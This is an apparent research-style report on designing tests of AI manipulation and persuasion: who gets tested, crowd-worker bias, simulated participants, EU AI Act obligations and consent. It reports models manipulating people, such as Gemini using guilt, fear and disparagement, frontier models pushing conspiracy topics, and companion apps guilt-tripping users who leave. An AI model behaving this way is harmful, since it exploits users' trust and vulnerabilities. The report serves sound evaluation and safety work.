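Some developers don't test manipulation on people. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model played MakeMeSay, a game where one AI tries to get another to say a secret codeword without using the word itself. Its opponent was a version of Grok 3 Mini, an older and smaller model. Grok 4.20 won only 8% of games, and xAI concluded that the model's persuasive abilities did not pose significant risks. But a model that is bad at this game could still be good at persuading a lonely person to send money, so the result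 provides little evidence about its effect on people of any age.

Other tests measure only how often a model tries to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research organization FAR.AI, describes one such test. In August 2025, several leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, nearly always tried to persuade on controversial topics and conspiracy theories.

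Public institutes work on a larger scale. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants in two years, according to its report *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). AISI found that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. If only 5% of the participants were over 65, each study might include only about a hundred older people, even though the total would be 4,000. The studies cover different questions, so their samples can't simply be added together.

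Academic researchers often recruit narrowly too. Salvi and colleagues' experiment on sponsored books, for instance, included only Americans who regularly read e-books.

### How crowd-workers differ from the public

Crowd-workers are younger than the general public on most platforms, according to *SCOOTER* (2025), a study of how people judge images altered to fool AI systems. The 83 Prolific participants in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) were also younger than the American population, as well as better educated. The paper notes that older people are hard to recruit.

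Recruitment platforms may not have enough older people to supply a sample that matches the population. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) aimed for 5,000 Americans who matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, but ended up with too many people aged 25 to 44 and too few over 65 because Prolific had trouble filling the less common groups. Even a sample that matched perfectly on those three traits could still differ from the population in online skill.

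Participants in *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), a phishing study on Prolific, used electronic devices a lot in their private lives. The paper cites earlier security research in which Prolific participants knew more about technology and used it more than the general population.

Crowd-workers also use AI a lot. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 63% of 2,500 Prolific workers surveyed in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. Only 12% of the older participants in the Kobe experiment had ever used a language model, though that experiment took place in another country and somewhat earlier, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a platform with so many regular users probably can't provide many people who find chatbots strange.

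Crowd-workers may also be unusually experienced at being studied. Sehgal and colleagues examined the records of 408 workers who used ChatGPT every week. Between December 2022 and February 2026, these workers completed 712,930 studies, or about 1,750 each, more than one a day. They volunteered their records and may be busier than most. Still, someone who has taken part in hundreds of studies has probably learned that a charity in an experiment may not exist and that a helpful chatbot may have hidden instructions.

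Some researchers select experienced workers because they tend to be reliable. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) accepted only people who had completed at least 100 studies on Prolific and had an approval rating of at least 95%. The oldest participant was 61 in one of its two surveys and 73 in the other. A rule like this also excludes people who are new to the platform, including pensioners who have just joined.

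Crowd-workers might also let AI answer for them, though this seems to be a small problem on Prolific so far. Sehgal and colleagues found help from ChatGPT in only 1% of submissions, although most of the workers had used it at least once, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases. They could not see workers' use of other chatbots, so the true figure may be higher. Still, persuasion tests on Prolific probably measure human responses, even if the participants aren't typical people.

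It isn't clear whether these differences make AI look more or less persuasive than it is. Experienced participants may be more suspicious, or they may go along with whatever they think the researcher wants. In the experiments in Kobe and the United States, neither being young nor using AI consistently made people harder to persuade. So developers can't assume that a result from crowd-workers is a lower or upper limit on how much AI would persuade everyone else.

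### What a narrow pool does to the result

Suppose that talking to an AI raises the share of people who accept some false claim by 10 percentage points among younger adults and by 20 points among people over 65. In a crowd-working pool where 5% of people are over 65, the average effect is:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.5 points

In a population where 22% of adults are over 65, it is:

0.78 × 10 + 0.22 × 20 = 12.2 points

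The narrow pool makes the average less than two points too low, which few developers would worry about. The larger problem is that readers can't see the 20-point effect on older people if the developer publishes only the overall average, even with a perfectly representative sample.

Reporting older people's results separately doesn't help much if there are few of them. A test with 1,000 participants from this pool has only 50 people over 65, of whom about 25 talk to the AI and 25 are in the control group. If about half the people in each group accept the claim, the margin of error for the AI's effect is:

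1.96 × √(0.25/25 + 0.25/25) ≈ 0.28, or 28 points either way

An observed effect of 20 points would therefore be compatible with anything from a 48-point increase to an 8-point decrease. For the 950 younger participants, the margin is only about 6 points, so the developer would have a good estimate for younger people but almost no information about older ones.

### Why reweighting doesn't solve the problem

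Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. In this example, each person over 65 would count 4.4 times (22% ÷ 5%), and each younger person about 0.82 times (78% ÷ 95%). The weighted average is then 12.2 points, which is correct for the population.

Reweighting increases the margin of error for the average from about 6 points to about 8, because the answers of 50 people now make up 22% of the result. It also doesn't improve the estimate for older people themselves, since counting the same 50 people 4.4 times adds no new information about them.

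Reweighting also assumes that the older people in the sample respond like older people elsewhere. Those who do online studies for pay may not. Suppose that the AI shifts them by only 12 points, because they are used to chatbots and to researchers' tricks, while it shifts most other people of their age by 20. The weighted average is then:

0.78 × 10 + 0.22 × 12 ≈ 10.4 points

The true figure is still about 12.2, so reweighting has barely helped, although the sample now appears to match the population. Weighting by AI use or time online as well as by age could bring the estimate closer, but only if the sample includes some older people who seldom go online. Weighting can't make up for groups that are missing entirely, such as people who don't use the internet, because there are no answers from them to weight.

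### When a narrow pool is good enough

Crowd-working platforms are fast and inexpensive. Sehgal and colleagues recruited their 2,500 survey participants on a single day in July 2026. Participants in one of the surveys in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* received $4.50 for about 17 minutes, so paying 1,000 people at that rate would cost $4,500 before any platform fees. Recruiting 1,000 people through randomly drawn home addresses would take much longer and cost far more. Without these platforms, a developer with a few weeks to test a model before release might not test it on people at all.

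King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, announced that Google DeepMind was releasing all the materials needed to run its manipulation experiments. Other researchers can use them to test a different model on the same kind of participants, or the same model on different participants, including older people. King cautions that behaviour in these controlled experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

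A narrow participant pool can work well for comparing two models. If both models' effects are five points smaller on crowd-workers than on the public, a test on crowd-workers will understate each effect but still give the correct difference between the models. This is probably the best defence of Google's comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This defence fails if the new model affects the missing people differently. Suppose the old model shifts younger people by 10 points and people over 65 by 20, as before, and the new one shifts the two groups by 10 and 40. In the pool with 5% over 65, the average effect rises from 10.5 to 11.5 points, a change far too small for a test with 1,000 people to detect. In the population, it rises from 12.2 to 16.6. The developer would conclude that the new model is no more persuasive than the old one, although its effect on older people has doubled.

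This could happen when a model gains a new ability, such as a convincing human voice. Crowd-workers who know about synthetic voices might react to it much as they did to text, while people who have never heard one might trust it far more. Akbulut and colleagues tested only text, but King writes that Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and images next. Those studies may need a different pool of participants, even if the current one was adequate for comparing text models.

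The comparison can also fail because the participant pool changes. Workers may become more suspicious of chatbots over time, or recognize a test they have taken before. A new model could then score lower than its predecessor did a year earlier, even if it is more persuasive. Developers can avoid this by retesting the old model alongside the new one and randomly assigning participants to one or the other.

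A correct comparison can show whether a model is more persuasive than the last one, but whether the model is safe to release also depends on how strongly it affects people.

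## Whether language models can stand in for the people tested

If crowd-working platforms have too few older people, an evaluator could simulate them instead. This helps only if a simulated 78-year-old widower reacts to a manipulative chatbot roughly as a real one would.

### How evaluators make simulated participants

An evaluator simulates a participant by giving a language model a written description of a person and a task, such as answering a survey or discussing a proposed law with an assistant. *UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tests draft surveys on 50 simulated people, including a 63-year-old maker of straw mats in Kurashiki, Japan, who left school at 15. In a persuasion test, one model writes the participant's messages while another tries to persuade the participant.

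Akbulut and colleagues simulated participants for Google DeepMind's policy experiments using four descriptions, which combined high or low knowledge of the subject with high or low resistance to advice. None mentioned age. For low knowledge and low resistance, they told the model that it usually lacked the information to resist the assistant's suggestions and tended to accept them. If a simulated participant then gives in, that may only show that the model follows instructions. Akbulut and colleagues avoided this problem by studying what Gemini wrote to the simulated participants, not how many it convinced.

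They used simulation because it gave them many more conversations than they could collect from people and let them give Gemini more adversarial instructions than would have been acceptable with real participants. Others use simulation mainly to save time and money. For the master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) had language models argue with other language models that played sceptics. Roy would have preferred human sceptics but lacked the time and resources, and presumed that models approximate human beliefs because they learn from human writing.

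### What the simulation has to get right

How closely a simulated participant must resemble a real person depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Purpose | Example | What must match real people |
|---|---|---|
| Provoking behaviour | Will the model ever use guilt on a user who wants to leave? | Very little, as long as the model also does it with real users |
| Ranking conditions | Is the new model more persuasive than the old one? | The order of the results |
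| Estimating an effect | How many people over 75 would change their minds? | The size of the effect in that group |

Hazra and colleagues need even less realism, because they use simulated people only to find faults in a survey before real people take it. In one example, the survey asked how often people had come across AI-generated content in the past month. Simulated people who knew little about AI reasoned that they might not recognize such content, and answered "rarely". Those who knew more answered "often". The answers therefore reflected the ability to notice AI-generated content as well as exposure to it, a problem that also affects survey questions about scam attempts. Finding this flaw is useful even if real people wouldn't answer in the same proportions.

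### More manipulation in simulated conversations

Akbulut and colleagues also had their AI judge count manipulative techniques in Gemini's conversations with simulated participants.

| Gemini's instructions | Manipulative replies to real participants | Manipulative replies to simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade the participant, using manipulative techniques | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Persuade the participant, with no instruction to use such techniques | 8.8% | 22.3% |
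| Help the participant decide | No such group | 1.9% |

The simulated rates were in the right order but more than twice as high as those with real people. The two persuasion conditions differed by 42 percentage points in the simulation, compared with 22 with real people. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and disparagement of other groups were the most common techniques with both simulated and real participants.

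Getting this order right is a weak test, since anyone would expect a model to manipulate more when told to. Comparing two models given the same instructions is harder, because the difference between them may be small.

Akbulut and colleagues think the rates differed because real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation. For instance, two of the four descriptions called for strong resistance, and Gemini may use more guilt and fear on someone who keeps objecting. The rates could also have risen if Gemini's instructions were harsher in the simulated conversations. Either way, the share of manipulative replies depends on more than the model, so even an evaluator who only counts guilt trips has to consider who the model is talking to.

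### Levels and rankings

While the DeepMind comparison concerns what the persuader wrote, *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tests whether simulated people make the same decisions as real ones. It uses an earlier experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The answers covered five subjects and began with strong, moderate or weak expressions of confidence, for 15 combinations in all. The table shows how often people and three small open models relied on the AI for college mathematics.

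| Confidence of the AI's answer | People | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 5% | 10% | 95% |
| Moderate | 59% | 9% | 3% | 95% |
| Weak | 15% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

An evaluator who used Qwen would conclude that people hardly ever rely on AI, while one who used Phi would conclude that they nearly always do.

Wang and Hu also tested larger models with a more careful method that used the probability of each choice and balanced the order of the options. The best of these, Mistral Small, was still wrong by 22.5 percentage points on average. Predicting the overall human average for every combination would give an error of 27.2 points, although that requires already knowing the human results.

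Another model, Qwen 72B, put the 15 combinations in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be a perfect match), but its predicted levels were off by an average of 30.9 points. The ranking is also less impressive than it seems, because most of the order comes from the obvious fact that people rely more on confident answers. Qwen 72B did badly on the smaller differences between subjects, with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 4.6 for assuming that the subject makes no difference.

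These results come from open models released in 2024 and a human experiment with only 50 people. Relying on half an answer is also different from giving in to an argument. But Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that in persuasion tests too, the ranking of leading models depended on which kind of simulated participant they had to persuade. When two simulations produce different rankings, at least one is wrong, and finding out which requires human data.

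### Differences between groups

A simulation can also match some groups of people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customers of an AI shop assistant on tasks such as exchanging a keyboard for one with different switches. The researchers sorted 18 tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often simulated customers succeeded in five attempts, then gave the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

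Americans succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 50% for simulated customers. These averages are close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Americans succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where simulated customers always failed, but only 39% of the time on tasks where simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time. Across the six levels of simulated success, the average error was 15.1 percentage points. Some of this error is probably chance, because simulated customers attempted each task only five times. If they would complete a task 20% of the time in the long run, they still have about a one in three chance of failing all five attempts.

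Seshadri and colleagues divided the Americans by age and by dialect, comparing white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Age | Success, Standard American English | Average error, Standard American English | Success, AAVE | Average error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49% | 13.0 points | 41% | 18.9 points |
| 35–54 | 52% | 11.3 points | 40% | 21.6 points |
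| 55 and over | 52% | 14.5 points | 33% | 20.5 points |

Dialect affected the error more than age did. Among speakers of Standard American English, the error varied by only about three points between age groups, which could easily be chance. Each group had about 40 people, except the oldest AAVE speakers, who numbered only 22. In a group of 40, chance alone would produce an average error of about five points even if the simulated customers matched the real people perfectly.

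The simulated customers had no stated age or dialect, so these figures show how well one generic customer matched each group. They don't show whether a model can imitate an older person. The American participants also came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, so the similar errors across age groups are weak evidence about people who are seldom online.

Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for real customers, and asked about twice as many questions. In a persuasion test, such habits could change what the persuader says next. When Seshadri and colleagues instructed the simulated customers to be less polite, the average error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English and by 5.5 points for those aged 55 and over.

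Telling the model whom to imitate didn't reliably help either. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, the error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya increased the error by 8.6 points.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found a more systematic problem with such descriptions. They gave four models the demographic details of real respondents to the American General Social Survey or the World Values Survey and asked the models to predict each person's answers. The models exaggerated the differences between groups, typically by a factor of two to four.

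In the American survey, for instance, the share of people with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in these answers, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. In the World Values Survey, people with different levels of education differed by less than five points on whether government should provide for everyone, compared with 74 points in the simulated answers.

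Part of this exaggeration could arise without any stereotype. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, a model that gives the most likely answer for each person will predict that everyone in the first group agrees and everyone in the second disagrees, turning a 10-point difference into a 100-point one. But Chen and colleagues also found exaggerated group differences when they asked the models for probabilities, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

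Asking for probabilities did improve the overall distribution of answers, which came close to the real one in the American survey. An evaluator who checks only the overall result could therefore trust a simulation that is badly wrong about particular groups.

### The simulated 80-year-old

None of these validation studies compared old people's reactions to manipulation with those of a model told to play an old person, so the result of such a comparison can only be inferred.

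A model asked to play an older person could act out a stereotype. Most Americans think that older people are likely to fall for online scams, and a model trained on what people write has presumably picked up this belief. If an evaluator tells the model that it is 80 and it hands over its savings, the test will seem to confirm that old people are gullible, when the model may only have repeated the stereotype.

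The exaggeration could be large. In the Kobe experiment, the shares of older participants and students who changed sides in the switch dilemma differed by 16 points. If a simulation exaggerated this gap two to four times, as Chen and colleagues' models did with differences in attitudes, the gap would be 32 to 64 points.

The simulation could also get the direction of a difference between groups wrong. In the American experiment with right and wrong AI answers, people under 25 were the worst at telling them apart. A model that portrays old people as gullible would probably miss this. In about half of Chen and colleagues' comparisons on the American survey, one of the leading models misidentified which group held the most extreme view. A model might also portray an 80-year-old as stubborn and suspicious, which would lead the evaluator to underestimate the danger.

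Simulating someone who knows little about technology may be even harder. A model has information about phishing and voice cloning, so it can only imitate ignorance of them. To do so, it has to select the point at which such a person would stop noticing that something is wrong. Real people don't choose when to miss a warning sign, and the model's selection may have little to do with how they go wrong.

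Deng and colleagues, who used simulated fraud to train older adults in China, came closer to checking their simulations because real older people saw them. One participant found the simulation sincere and realistic, but participants also said the language lacked warmth, and one expected real scammers to be more exhausting. These are opinions about how the conversations felt. To test a simulated victim, researchers would have to compare how often it and real older people give in to the same messages.

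The Kobe experiment could provide such a test. Researchers could give a model each participant's age, experience with AI and first answer, show it the argument the participant read, and see whether it changes sides when the participant did. With 74 older participants, the check would be rough, but it could show whether the model greatly exaggerates the effect of age.

### More realistic simulations

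The best answer to these criticisms is that evaluators can build better simulations than a short description and an ordinary prompt produce. Moore and colleagues built a simulated participant that keeps track of its beliefs, and tested it against people in persuasive conversations. Its beliefs form a small network in which, for example, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans supports the belief that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each message from the persuader into separate arguments and identifies the beliefs that each one affects. A program then adjusts the probabilities of those beliefs, and the language model writes a reply to match.

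For comparison, real participants talked with GPT-5 and reported their belief after each of its messages. About half hardly changed their belief. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then partly shifted back toward their starting belief. An AI judge read conversations and belief reports and rated how human the participants seemed, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80.0 on average, simulated participants with belief networks scored 81.3, and simulated participants without belief networks scored 64.7.

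This is progress on persuasion, but a simulated participant can seem human to an AI judge and still change its mind too often. The simulated participants differed in whether logic, emotion or authority swayed them most, but they did not differ in age or digital skill.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, instead told models how to change their beliefs, using equations from psychology and economics. One of these describes people who respond too little to evidence:

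new belief = c × old belief + (1 − c) × belief that the evidence justifies

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that an investment is a fraud, and the evidence justifies 80%. She moves to 80% if c is 0, but only to 50% if c is 0.5. Large models could follow such rules fairly well, and training helped small ones.

This method could avoid the stereotype, because the evaluator can vary c without mentioning anyone's age. But Cheng and colleagues measured how well the models followed the equations, not how well they predicted real people's decisions. To simulate older people this way, researchers would first need to measure how older people respond to evidence.

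Interviews are another way to make simulated people more realistic. Hazra and colleagues mention an earlier project by Park and colleagues that based simulated people on two-hour interviews with a thousand real ones. According to Wang and Hu, such simulated people can reproduce some survey answers and experimental results. A long interview should make the model less likely to rely on a stereotype, since it might reveal that an 80-year-old used to investigate fraud for a bank. But reproducing survey answers doesn't show that the simulated people would respond to manipulation as the real ones would. Researchers would also have to find and interview older people who are seldom online.

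Newer models may be better, but Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the effect of demographics more than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and less capable model. Changing the model can also change the results. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer, the same shop assistant's success rate rose from 67% to 76%. A developer who upgraded the simulated customer between two tests could mistake such a rise for an improvement in the assistant.

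Finally, evaluators could use a small human sample to correct the simulation. They would give each real participant a simulated counterpart with the same description, measure how far the simulation is off on average, and adjust the results from a much larger number of simulated people. None of the studies described here tested this on persuasion. It can remove the average error, but the result is only precise if the simulation predicts individual people well. If r is the correlation between real people's answers and those of their counterparts, the margin of error shrinks at best to:

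√(1 − r²) × the margin from the human sample alone

The earlier example, a test with 50 people over 65, had a margin of 28 percentage points. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce it only to about 27 points, and a correlation of 0.8 to about 17. A correlation as high as 0.8 seems unlikely from demographic descriptions alone. Chen and colleagues' models predicted individual answers no better than a table of the most common answer for each demographic group, and they did much worse than that on the World Values Survey.

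As with reweighting, the human sample must include the people of interest. In the shopping study, the error for AAVE speakers was nearly twice that for speakers of Standard American English, so a correction based on one group could be badly wrong for the other.

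## For whom manipulation tests should be run

Developers have to choose test participants carefully, because reweighting and simulation can't replace people who were never tested. They could test the general public, the system's users, the people it sways most easily, or the people who would lose most from being manipulated.

Suppose a bank's app includes an AI assistant that sometimes steers customers toward a fund with high fees. It has 100,000 users, who fall into three groups.

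| Invented figures | Users | Effect of the assistant | People steered | Loss per person | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working customers | 80,000 | 10 points | 8,000 | $500 | $4.0 million |
| Recently unemployed customers | 5,000 | 30 points | 1,500 | $1,000 | $1.5 million |
| Retired customers | 15,000 | 15 points | 2,250 | $10,000 | $22.5 million |

A test of typical users would involve mostly working people. Researchers would recruit the unemployed to test the most easily swayed, and the retired to test those with the most to lose. A sample of the general public would include many people who don't have the app, such as pensioners who still bank at a branch.

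### The case for each group

The main reason to test the general public is that the developer of a general-purpose model can't know who will encounter it. Other companies build the model into their products, and criminals may use it on people who have never opened a chatbot. Results from random samples of adults can also be compared from year to year. However, the average can hide a severe effect on a small group. A public sample may still reveal vulnerable people whom the developer never thought to look for, but only if it is large.

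Testing actual users makes sense because an assistant can only steer people who talk to it. But a new product has no users yet, and later users may differ from the first ones. The developer can partly solve this by recruiting users of similar products before release and repeating the test afterwards. Testing users doesn't help with fraud, since the victim of a cloned voice isn't a user of the software that produced it.

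A test on the people who are most easily swayed can provide a rough upper limit on how much an assistant can sway users. If it can't steer them, it probably can't steer anyone else. These people are hard to identify because the experiments in Kobe and the United States pointed to different age groups, so a developer who simply recruits 80-year-olds may be relying on a stereotype.

A developer should first run a broad test, find the group with the largest effect, and then test new people from that group. The second test matters because part of the group's lead in the first is probably due to chance. The developer should also compare people by circumstances, such as a recent job loss, and not only by age.

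The people who would lose most deserve attention because the damage depends on how much each person loses as well as how many people the assistant steers. In the example, retired customers make up 15% of users and bear 80% of the losses. Counting losses in dollars can give too much weight to the rich, since a wealthy retiree may hardly notice losing $10,000 while an unemployed customer who loses $1,000 can't pay the rent. Measuring losses relative to savings and income corrects much of this problem. No experiment can put someone's pension at stake, so the developer has to measure how easily people are steered over small sums and estimate the potential loss separately.

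For a finished product, actual users are probably the best starting point, with extra participants from the groups that would lose most from being manipulated. For a general-purpose model before release, a sample of the general public is a better start, with more participants from groups the developer has reason to worry about.

### What EU law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains two bans on manipulation. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The other covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

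Neither ban requires companies to run manipulation tests or specifies whom to test. But companies have a good reason to test, because both bans cover unintended effects. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, it matters whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took steps to prevent it, such as prior testing.

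The guidelines' usual standard for the ban on manipulative techniques is the effect on the "average" individual in the group that the system targets. Authorities can instead consider specific individuals, for instance when the manipulation is highly personalized or affects a vulnerable group. A company that sells an investment assistant to retired people should therefore consider the assistant's effect on the average retired person, not the average adult.

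The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers age, including both childhood and old age. It doesn't list unfamiliarity with technology, although the Commission notes that some older people struggle with modern AI and that disadvantaged people usually have lower digital literacy. It doesn't list loneliness either, so a lonely 40-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot every evening would have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities may protect someone who is temporarily unemployed. In one respect it also requires less proof than the ban on manipulative techniques, since nobody has to show that the system appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision.

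Both bans took effect in February 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists them, now among nine prohibited practices. A violation can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission announced that enforcement of the prohibitions would begin on that date. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* points out that the guidelines are not binding and that authorities have to assess each case individually.

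The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models covers harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, but it is no more specific about test participants. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories commit to tests that match the model's expected use and whose results hold outside the test. The chapter's glossary lists documenting how the test differs from the real world as one way to show that the results hold. The chapter mentions interviews and surveys about effects on vulnerable groups only as one of several possible ways to gather background information. Neither its measures on risk analysis nor its appendix on model evaluations requires any particular group of participants.

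A signatory could therefore probably limit its tests to crowd-workers, provided it explained how they differ from the model's users. The timetable may even encourage this, because at least 20 working days is considered appropriate for most evaluations in the appendix. That is plenty of time to use a crowd-working platform, but probably too little to recruit hundreds of older people by letter.

The Commission's AI Office could ask signatories of the code who took part in their evaluations, because they must give it a detailed description of those evaluations on request. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office sent providers its first formal requests for information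 on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

### Minors and heavy users

Crowd-workers are normally adults, so tests that rely on them leave out children. The Commission considers people under 18 especially likely to form attachments to AI systems, and therefore easier to manipulate. It also holds that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. There is little experimental evidence on how easily chatbots sway children. The American teenagers who watched scam videos about free game currency did about as well as adults, but that is weak evidence of how easily a companion chatbot could manipulate a 13-year-old who has talked to it every night for a year.

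Tests also tend to miss the effects of heavy use, even when heavy users take part, because most tests cover a single conversation and emotional dependence may take months to develop. Akbulut and colleagues suggest companionship, romance and mental health as topics for future tests.

Most data on AI use measure how many people use it rather than how much time they spend on it. Most Prolific workers use ChatGPT at least weekly, but that could mean asking one question about a recipe or talking to it for four hours a day. Heavy users are probably younger than average, since far more students than older people in Kobe had ever used a language model. However, neither study shows who spends the most time with chatbots.

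A small number of heavy users can account for much of the total exposure. Suppose 5% of a companion app's users talk to it for three hours a day and the rest for ten minutes:

- Heavy users: 0.05 × 180 = 9 minutes per average user
- Everyone else: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 minutes per average user

The heavy users account for almost half of all conversation time, but a random sample of 200 users would include only about ten of them. If the developer instead picks users in proportion to the time they spend on the app, about half of the sample will be heavy users. The developer can do this with its own usage records.

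### Consent, risk and debriefing

A manipulation test usually has to hide its purpose, because people who know that a chatbot will try to steer them are on their guard. Adults can agree to a study without knowing every detail and learn the truth afterwards. Researchers normally need a parent's permission to study a child, as well as the child's agreement. A study of companion chatbots would therefore miss children who use one without their parents' knowledge, and asking the parents for permission could reveal that use. People with dementia may be unable to consent.

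Researchers also can't ethically cause the harm they want to prevent. Akbulut and colleagues worked under an ethics committee chaired by independent academics. After the experiments, participants watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz to check their understanding. That seems adequate for an adult who has heard false praise for an imaginary food supplement. But a quiz can't show whether a false belief has returned a month later, or how a lonely teenager copes with learning that an affectionate companion was following instructions.

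The stakes have to be small as well. In the American experiments, participants could give up a bonus of $3 or invest an extra dollar. Someone who risks a dollar on a chatbot's advice may call her daughter before moving $50,000. But a real assistant that has given good advice for months may be trusted far more than one a participant first used ten minutes ago. Results with small stakes could therefore overstate or understate people's vulnerability. Larger payments would be more realistic, but they could pressure poor people into joining a study they would otherwise refuse.

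Studies often leave out the people of greatest concern. In the Kobe experiment by Tamura and colleagues, no participant reported a history of dementia or of a neurological or psychiatric disorder, so the results can't show how people with these conditions would respond.

Leaving vulnerable people out of a test doesn't protect them from the product. If it goes on sale anyway, they will encounter it without an ethics committee or a debriefing. This is a good argument for studies that add little to the risks people already face, but it doesn't justify exposing a depressed 14-year-old to a new form of manipulation to study its effects.

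### Safer ways to test

The most useful substitute may be an experiment that removes manipulation. Suppose a companion app says it feels hurt whenever a user logs off. The company could remove that message for a random half of its heavy users, then compare how long the two groups stay online, how much they spend and how well they sleep. Nobody would face more manipulation than before. But this only works after release, and it is only defensible while the company doesn't know whether the message does harm. If it knows the message does harm, it should remove it for everyone.

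Before release, a developer can have the assistant promote one of two equally good options, such as two savings accounts with identical terms. This measures how easily people are steered without leaving them worse off. The test may overstate the danger, since people have little reason to resist when both options are equally good.

Adult testers can find out how a chatbot treats children without exposing a child to it. They can write to it as a 13-year-old would, using real children's messages as a model, and count how often it flatters the user, makes them feel guilty or discourages them from leaving. Simulated children would be cheaper, but the rates could be far off, as they were when Gemini talked to simulated adults. Both methods measure only the chatbot's propensity to manipulate, not its effect on children.

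Researchers can also study past conversations. Workers on Prolific have shared their ChatGPT records for research, and heavy users of companion apps might do the same. These records can show how often a chatbot tries to keep people talking and how those people respond. Volunteers may differ from other users, and without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot changed their behaviour.

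Researchers studying effects on teenagers can test 18- to 20-year-olds, the group closest in age who can consent for themselves. A large effect on them would be a strong reason to worry about younger users, but a small one would be little reassurance about 12-year-olds.

### Separating age from familiarity

The Kobe experiment could hardly separate the effects of age from those of AI experience, because most of the students had used a language model and few of the older participants had. A better design would recruit four groups of equal size, dividing both young and older people into those with low and high AI experience. For example, "young" could mean 18 to 30 and "older" 65 and over. "Low" could mean having used a chatbot no more than a few times, and "high" having used one every week for a year.

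If older people are easier to sway than younger people at both levels of digital experience, age or something that comes with it probably matters. If inexperienced people in both age groups are easier to sway than experienced people, familiarity probably protects people. Before the experiment, the researchers should also measure time online, technical skill, knowledge of scams and AI literacy.

Researchers have to recruit some participants offline. Letters to addresses from a population register would reach people who don't use email, and sessions could take place in a library or at home. Every group should include some people recruited online and some recruited offline. If all the young experts were recruited through Prolific and all the older beginners by letter, a difference between them could be due to the recruitment method.

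It will be hard to recruit enough young people who have never used a language model and enough older people who have. In Kobe, only 16% of students had never used one, and only 12% of older participants had. At those rates, finding 784 of each would require screening about 4,900 young people and 6,500 older ones. Older users are presumably easier to find now, and young non-users harder.

The researchers would then record three things separately:

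- Exposure: for a month before the experiment, participants keep a diary or share phone and chatbot logs that show how often someone or something tries to influence them.
- Susceptibility: within each group, a random half talk to a persuasive assistant and the others read neutral information. The difference in their choices is the assistant's effect.
- Harm: participants report their savings, their income and whether anyone else checks large payments. A year later, researchers ask about actual losses.

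Even this design can't prove that experience causes the difference, because people choose how much they use AI. A 22-year-old who avoids chatbots may be unusually suspicious of them. To test the effect of experience directly, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the inexperienced people a chatbot to use for three months before the experiment.

### How many people it takes

Suppose the outcome is a yes-or-no choice, such as whether someone picks the promoted fund, and about half the participants say yes. To detect an effect of 10 percentage points, the number of people needed in each arm of the experiment is:

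(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.10² = 392

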